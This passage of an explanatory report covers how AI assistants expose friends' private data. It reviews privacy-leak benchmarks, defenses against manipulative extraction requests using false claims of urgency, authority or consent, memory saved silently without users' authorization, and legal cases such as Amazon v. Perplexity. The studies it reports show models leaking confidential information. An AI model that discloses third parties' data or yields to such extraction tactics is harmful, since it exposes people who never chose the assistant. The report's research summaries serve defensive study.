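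| Shared systems | Two separate users' data end up in the same temporary storage |
| Information about others | Jess's email is in Ruth's inbox |
| Sensing | Ruth's meeting recorder picks up Tom's voice |

The last two routes can affect people who never use or hear from the assistant, but researchers have paid them less attention. Chen and colleagues identified 118 separate risks in the studies and recorded 123 ways people were involved in them. Only 23 of those ways were indirect, and only eight concerned people whose information was in someone else's data. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how common each problem is.

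One study in the review found that an agent could combine details from a user's messages, emails and calendar to infer sensitive facts about the people around them. AgentCIBench and AgentCIScope would have trouble catching this, since they test for secrets that the researchers wrote into the apps. Suppose Jess had never mentioned her pregnancy, but had canceled a skiing trip, stopped ordering wine and asked Ruth about her doctor. If an assistant inferred that Jess was pregnant and told Omar, it would reveal a secret that wasn't written down anywhere.

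### Talking to another agent

If Omar also has an assistant, Ruth's may negotiate the date with his rather than write to him. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) investigated whether models disclose more when the recipient seems to be a machine. Their earlier work had found leaks in 68.8% of exchanges between agents and 27.2% of exchanges with people, but the two kinds of exchange also differed in other ways, such as message format.

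In the new experiment, four models received the same confidential records and privacy rules, and only the description of the recipient and the format of the reply changed. When the models replied in plain text, they leaked personal data to a human in 83.3% of cases and to an AI agent in 94.8%. When they had to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the rates were almost the same, at 82.6% for a human and 83.1% for an AI agent.

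The rates are high because the researchers wrote requests designed to extract the data. With ordinary requests, the models leaked data in 12% of cases. The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A follow-up experiment makes the explanation less clear. GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 pieces of information to an ordinary human user, 4.8 to a human software engineer, and 5.0 to an AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could be due to chance, so GPT-4o may have disclosed more because the setting sounded technical, whether or not the recipient was human. The follow-up didn't confirm the effect for Llama 3.3, which had shown the largest difference in the main experiment, 23 percentage points.

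The evidence that models generally trust machines more than people is weak. There is still good reason to test messages between agents separately, because Ruth would probably look over an invitation before it went to Omar but may never see what her assistant told his.

### Several people sharing one assistant

A shared assistant may have information about everyone in the room. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) simulated 40 conversations in which two people shared a virtual room with an assistant. Each person had a profile of eight facts, only four of which came up in the conversation.

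Sometimes one person asked the assistant about the other. The assistant gave better answers when it had both profiles, but it also used facts that the other person hadn't revealed. One model did this in 45.3% of its answers. For example, if Omar asked what Jess might like to do on Friday, the assistant might suggest somewhere without alcohol because her profile said she didn't drink, even though she hadn't told Omar.

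The researchers tested three fairly small open models, chosen partly because each could run on a single graphics card. The best commercial models might do better. But the models were using all the relevant information they had, which is usually what users want from an assistant. They weren't confusing the two people or responding to a trick.

Group conversations seem to make disclosure more likely, and a mistake in a group reaches more people. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group chats, found high leakage in every model by default, with smaller open models the most vulnerable. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes a simulation in which one model held private information and another sought it. Models passed information to people who were entitled to it when they needed it, but also to people who weren't entitled to it.

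### What an assistant remembers

An assistant with memory can also reveal information from a conversation long after it ends. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarizes two tests of how assistants use what they remember. In CIMemories, leading models revealed facts about the user that were inappropriate for the task at rates of up to 69%. In PersistBench, models wrongly carried information from one area of the user's life into another, with a median failure rate of 53%.

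People also have limited control over what goes into memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created silently, without the user's authorization. If Ruth never asked her assistant to save Jess's news, she has little reason to look for it and delete it.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, found that what an assistant remembers about a user can also lead it to record more. They simulated a user with 24 personal attributes who talked to a support assistant over several sessions. More of those attributes could be correctly inferred from the accumulated record with memory on than with it off, and the gap grew from one session to the next. The assistant would mention an earlier fact or guess as if it were settled, and the user would confirm it or let it pass, so it went back into the record.

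These memory tests are about the user's own information. Someone should test the same process with information about friends, because friends could easily fare worse. Ruth could correct an assistant that wrongly assumed she was a vegetarian, but her friend Jess isn't part of the conversation and can't correct a guess about herself.

### Cases involving real users

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but researchers have documented some cases with real people. In WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, a journalist pasted in other people's WhatsApp messages to get help with an article. The people who wrote the messages may never have found out. Sharing them was the journalist's decision rather than a mistake by the model, and any of the models above could have handled the request perfectly without protecting the senders.

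Shared accounts have caused trouble between people who know each other. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which people who shared an AI assistant account deleted their histories or stopped using the assistant because others could read what they wrote. Someone who asked privately about a disagreement could later be confronted by the person they had asked about. In another study, parents read their children's conversations with AI, which may be sensible for a young child but leaves an older one with little privacy.

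A third case comes from *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which analyzes the reaction to a social media post about people using AI search tools to compile students' personal data without permission. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, many from people who felt helpless. Much of the information, such as names and schools, was already public, but the tools made it quick to combine. As with Kogan's voter profiles, the combined data was more revealing than the separate pieces.

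In cases like this, other people need protection from the user. Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) includes this among its categories of privacy incidents, describing a malicious user who has a model infer personal details about a bystander. The tests of careless disclosure assume that the user means well, so they can't show whether an assistant would refuse to help a malicious one.

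None of these cases involved an assistant mistakenly sending a friend's secret to the wrong person, which is what most of the tests measure. That doesn't show such mistakes are rare, because Chen and colleagues didn't systematically search industry reports or legal cases, and the people affected would often be unable to tell what had happened. For example, if Omar congratulated Jess on her pregnancy, she would probably assume that Ruth had told him.

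## Which safeguards carry over to AI assistants

People rarely find out when a friend's assistant has exposed something about them, so their protection can't depend on catching the mistake. Facebook's history suggests where the protection should go. Five things went wrong on its platform, and each suggests a control for assistants:

| What went wrong at Facebook | Control for an assistant | Main cost |
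|---|---|---|
| Apps got broad access by default | Filter data on the user's device and send only what the task needs | Someone has to define the need in advance |
| Friends had no say | Check each disclosure against what the friend could expect, and tell friends about access where that is practical | Another model has to read the same private messages |
| Facebook relied on developers' promises | Have software enforce and log the access that developers declare | More work for developers |
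| Nobody could recall the copies | Delete retrieved data after the task | The assistant remembers less |
| Favored partners kept their access | Apply the same published conditions to every assistant, including the platform's own | Compliance is hardest for small companies |

Researchers have built and tested filters and disclosure checks. The case for the other controls rests more on what happened at Facebook than on experiments.

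### Filtering data before it leaves the user's device

Li and colleagues, who measured how much Google data ordinary apps request, also built a system to reduce it. They called it OAuthHub, after OAuth, the standard method by which apps get access tokens. Ruth gives the token for her Gmail to a program on her own phone or computer, and outside companies have to go through that program. For Uber's travel feature, it would work like this:

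1. Uber declares what data it wants, how to filter it and when it will need it, in a format that software can read.
2. Ruth sees a summary and a preview of the data that Uber would receive, and she approves.
3. The program on her phone fetches her email from Google.
4. It picks out the flight confirmations and extracts the dates and times.
5. It sends only those dates and times to Uber.

Jess's news about her pregnancy never leaves the phone, whatever Uber's privacy policy allows. Google doesn't have to change anything either.

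To test the system, 18 computer science students wrote filters for tasks such as finding Zoom meetings in a calendar and receipts in an inbox. The researchers then ran the filters on their own data. The filters held back 96% of 500 emails, 97% of 97 calendar events and 44% of nine form responses. These percentages don't measure how sensitive the remaining data was. If Omar had forwarded a pharmacy receipt to Ruth, a filter for receipts would let it through.

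Filtering had a modest effect on speed and energy use. It added about 0.2 seconds to a request on a computer and 0.85 seconds on a phone. It raised the phone's energy use 12% to 39% above idle, compared with 16% for a messaging app.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Ruth would have to install the program, and developers would have to support it even though some would rather have the data. Supporting it might gain them some users. In a survey of about 100 people, 42.5% said they were unlikely to grant Zoom's usual calendar request, compared with 12% for the filtered version. Li and colleagues drew their apps mostly from workplace marketplaces and haven't tested the system on social networks.

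Filtering data for a general assistant is harder than filtering it for Uber, because nobody can write the filter until Ruth has made her request. For the birthday dinner, the program could still easily tell the assistant that Ruth is busy on Friday without revealing Tom's hospital appointment. Food restrictions are harder to pick out, because a fixed rule won't recognize every way a friend might mention an allergy.

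A small language model on Ruth's phone could read the emails and send the AI company only "no nuts, no alcohol", so the company wouldn't learn which guest wasn't drinking, or why. Mireshghallah and Li recommend this kind of local filtering, along with systems that divide the work between a device and the cloud. However, the small model would probably make more mistakes than a large one, and missing an allergy could be dangerous.

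### Advising the assistant before it replies

Filtering limits what the AI company receives, but the assistant still has to decide what to tell Omar. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, compared three ways to improve that decision:

- **Standing instructions:** The assistant receives general privacy rules at the start.
- **A guard:** A second model checks each outgoing message and either allows or blocks it.
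- **An instructor:** A second model reads what the assistant has just retrieved and advises it on what to share before it writes a reply.

Suppose Omar's assistant asks Ruth's assistant what time the dinner is and why Jess has stopped drinking. If the reply answers both questions, a guard can block it, but then Omar doesn't get the time either. An instructor can advise Ruth's assistant to give the time and decline the question about Jess.

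The researchers tested this with simulated conversations among three AI agents. One gave personal information to a second, and a third tried to get it from the second. Each situation had one to three items that the second agent should share and one to three that it should protect. They scored it on two measures:

- **Privacy** = 1 − (protected items shared ÷ all protected items)
- **Helpfulness** = appropriate items shared ÷ all appropriate items

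An untrained guard scored 47.0% on privacy and an untrained instructor scored 75.9%, compared with 35.5% with no defense. Wen and colleagues then improved all three defenses using conversations in which an agent had leaked something. To train the instructor, they cut off each conversation just before the bad advice, had the model try again, and rewarded advice that led the agent to share the right items.

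| Defense after improvement | Privacy | Helpfulness | Privacy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Standing instructions | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

The privacy and helpfulness scores come from 100 new situations. For the last column, the researchers used the 15 training situations and searched for requests that could defeat each defense, such as ones with false claims of urgency, authority or consent.

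The guard was less helpful because it blocked messages without explaining how to fix them, so the agent sometimes kept rewriting a message until it gave up. Before training, the guard also tended to treat information as fine to pass on because it had arrived without being blocked. Facebook made a similar mistake when it treated what Omar shared with Ruth as available to her apps.

Privacy is easy to improve if the agent can also withhold information it should share. When the researchers rewarded the instructor only for protecting information, the privacy score was 97.4%, but the agent shared only 48.0% of the appropriate items.

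These results are promising, but the test was fairly artificial. The agents used small models that were old by late 2026, and the researchers decided in advance which items were private. Even the best defense leaked about 6% of the protected items, and about 20% under attack. It also runs a second model whenever the assistant retrieves something, and that model has to read Jess's email too. Jess still has no say, since the model only estimates what she would want.

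### Telling people what their friends have exposed

In a 2017 experiment, Harkous and Aberer tried to help people take friends' choices into account when choosing apps. They redesigned Google Drive's permission screen to show what percentage of a person's files a company could already read, including through collaborators. They then asked 141 people to choose between apps that did the same job. When a friend had already installed one of the two apps, 53% of people chose that app with the ordinary screen and 88% chose it with the new one.

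When people chose a company that already had access, no additional company got it. In simulations, this habit slowed the growth of people's exposure by 70% in a network modeled on Google Drive and by 40% in a network of academic authors. People didn't have to care about their friends' privacy, because they were protecting their own files.

With AI assistants, the same screen would draw even more users to the largest company. If Jess learned that one company could already read most of her conversations through her friends, she would have a reason to choose its assistant too, because fewer companies would then have her messages. Google could calculate the percentage for Gmail because it has every Gmail user's mail. An outside AI company would have to match people across its users' accounts, which would create a new privacy problem.

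About 90% of the participants wanted to know when a friend installed an app that could read their shared files, and 75% to 78% were happy for collaborators to get the same notice when they installed one themselves. But these notices suit a few shared folders better than an inbox. If Ruth connected her email to an assistant, the notice might go to hundreds of people, most of whom had written to her only once.

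Chen and colleagues argue for assistants that preserve boundaries between the people whose information they handle. In Jess's case, the assistant could save her request for secrecy along with her news, or not save the news at all. Neither option would require notices, but Jess would still have to trust an assistant she hadn't chosen.

### Logs and deletion

Facebook relied on developers' promises, but OAuthHub enforces some limits on data access in software. If Uber declares that it needs flight dates, the program on the user's phone sends only flight dates and logs each request. The user can revoke the access or limit how often Uber uses it. Li and colleagues wrote such declarations for 218 apps. Only six needed data at times the user's device couldn't predict, for example because a colleague had changed some shared code.

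The log is a better check than the annual statements that developers must now give Facebook under the FTC's order, which depend on developers answering honestly. But the log ends when the data reach the developer. If Uber sold the dates, Ruth's log would show only that Uber had received them, so an outside assessor would need to inspect what Uber did with them.

Deleting data after each task would address the problem of copies. A later promise to delete can be unreliable, as the certificates signed by Cambridge Analytica and Kogan show. Some AI companies have moved toward keeping more data. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for personal users who didn't opt out of training. It could keep conversations for up to ten years if users had rated them. They also found that data from connectors could end up in several places,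 and that users of ChatGPT and Claude had to delete it manually.

A company may also be unable to keep a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve users' chats, including ones they had deleted. OpenAI no longer has to preserve new chats under that order, but the case showed that people can lose control of their stored data because of a lawsuit they have no part in.

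Forgetting has drawbacks for Ruth's friends too. Omar would want her assistant to remember his nut allergy the next time she plans a dinner. The assistant could look it up in her email again, which would be slower but would avoid keeping a second copy. Deletion can also destroy evidence of a leak. To reduce this problem, a company could record that the assistant opened an email from Jess, but not keep what she wrote.

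### The household exemption

The GDPR's exemption for personal or household activity covers a person's letters and address book even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives, as the EU's highest court explained in *Ryneš* (2014). Asking an AI assistant to look up a friend's number in that address book probably doesn't change that.

Otherwise the court has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš*, it held that the exemption didn't cover a man whose security camera filmed the street as well as his home. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden had posted details about her colleagues, including one woman's foot injury, on a public website. The exemption didn't apply because anyone on the internet could read those details. Ruth could lose the exemption in the same way if she had her assistant post Jess's news publicly. She could also lose it by using the assistant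 to manage clients.

Ruth's exemption doesn't automatically cover the company. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. If the company only follows Ruth's instructions, it may count as a "processor", with duties such as keeping the data secure. If it decides to train a model on Jess's email, it becomes a "controller", which needs its own legal basis and has duties to Jess.

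One company can have different responsibilities for different uses of the same data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the court held that an online shop with Facebook's Like button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterward. By the same reasoning, a court could treat answering Ruth's question separately from training on Jess's words.

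None of these cases involved an AI assistant, and regulators have only begun to address them. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO warned that companies might define their purposes for using personal data too broadly to allow open-ended tasks. It also expected that it would be hard to decide which company is responsible for what. Britain's data-protection law has a similar household exemption.

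### Can Ruth delegate her reading?

Ruth could object that she is only delegating something she is free to do herself. She is allowed to read Jess's emails, and she could hire a secretary to read them. If her assistant needed consent from everyone who had written to her, it would be almost useless. It would have to open an email from a stranger to find out whom to ask. Anyone who never replied could prevent Ruth from searching part of her own inbox.

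This is a good argument against requiring consent for reading, but it doesn't justify everything the company might do after the assistant has read the email. Several limits would still let Ruth delegate the task.

One safeguard is to let the company use Jess's email only for what Ruth requested. A good secretary already works this way, and wouldn't sell notes from an employer's letters. But this limit restrains the company more than it restrains Ruth. If she asked the assistant to work out which of her friends was pregnant, the limit would allow it because she had requested it. Jess would have to rely on Ruth not to ask, or on the assistant to refuse.

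A ban on keeping the data is harder to reconcile with delegation, because Ruth may want the assistant to remember things as a secretary would. A secretary, though, doesn't work for millions of other people at once. A reasonable compromise would be to keep what Ruth explicitly asks the assistant to remember and delete the rest when the task is finished. Some of her friends' information would still be in its memory, but she would at least have chosen to keep it.

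Banning the use of correspondents' messages for training and advertising seems the easiest limit to defend. The assistant can plan the dinner just as well without either use. The company would lose some training data, which might slow improvements, but Mireshghallah and Li found that companies already excluded business customers' data from training by default, so they can evidently run assistants on those terms.

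They could reply that personal users pay less and provide data in return. Ruth can agree to that for her own data, but some of the data she would provide is Jess's.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Platforms also want a say in whether Ruth can use an assistant on their sites. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

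Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found that Amazon was likely to win under federal and California computer-crime laws. In her view, the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to a summary on Mondaq.

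The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order on 4 August. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges found the case different from an earlier one that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, a service that combined people's social media accounts.

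The ruling partly supports Ruth's argument about delegation. The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon also remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. If Ruth is the one accessing the site, she may also be breaking its terms.

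The ruling also doesn't protect other people's data. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the page. If Ruth is buying Leah a present, a screenshot could include Leah's address. Perplexity would then have a copy, even though Ruth was legally the one who visited Amazon.

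Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that by 21 September, Amazon had filed an amended complaint alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

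The appeals court relied on a description in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon can prove that they do, the lower court could reach a different result.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta, whose Muse was shut out of Amazon's store, has tried to keep other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. In 2025, EU regulators began examining new terms for WhatsApp's business customers out of concern that they would leave Meta's chatbot as the only one on the app. Meta then offered to admit rivals for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee too high for them to afford.

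On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

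The Commission published the full decision in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order is temporary, so it doesn't settle whether Meta broke competition law.

### When a ban protects friends and when it protects the platform

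A chatbot on WhatsApp receives the messages people send it. Ruth can message it without giving it access to her chats with Omar, although she could paste in something he sent. She could do the same with Meta's own assistant, so excluding rival chatbots protects Omar very little while giving Meta a valuable advantage.

If Facebook blocked an assistant from reading Ruth's feed, Omar's posts would stay out of another company's records, and Facebook would keep a competitor away from its data. Omar's and Facebook's interests coincide here, as they did when Facebook ended most apps' access to friends' data.

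| Platform's rule | Does it protect friends? | Does it protect the platform's business? |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside assistants from reading friends' posts | Yes, except from the platform's own assistant | Yes |
| Ban rival chatbots that see only what users send them | Hardly | Yes |
| Limit retention and training for every assistant, including the platform's own | Yes | No |
| Admit every assistant without conditions | No | No |

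The third rule in the table is the fairest way to prevent special exceptions like Facebook's whitelist. A platform would publish what an assistant may read and what the company behind it may do with the data, and apply the same conditions to its own assistant. If Meta wouldn't let a rival train on messages that Ruth shares from her chats with Omar, it shouldn't train Meta AI on them either.

Even if the same strict rule applied to every assistant, it could favor the largest companies, because a small company may struggle to pay for a security assessment that Google or Meta can easily afford. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring less of assistants that process data on the user's device and keep none of it. They would also need to inspect the platform's own assistant, because a platform has little reason to report that its own product breaks the rules.
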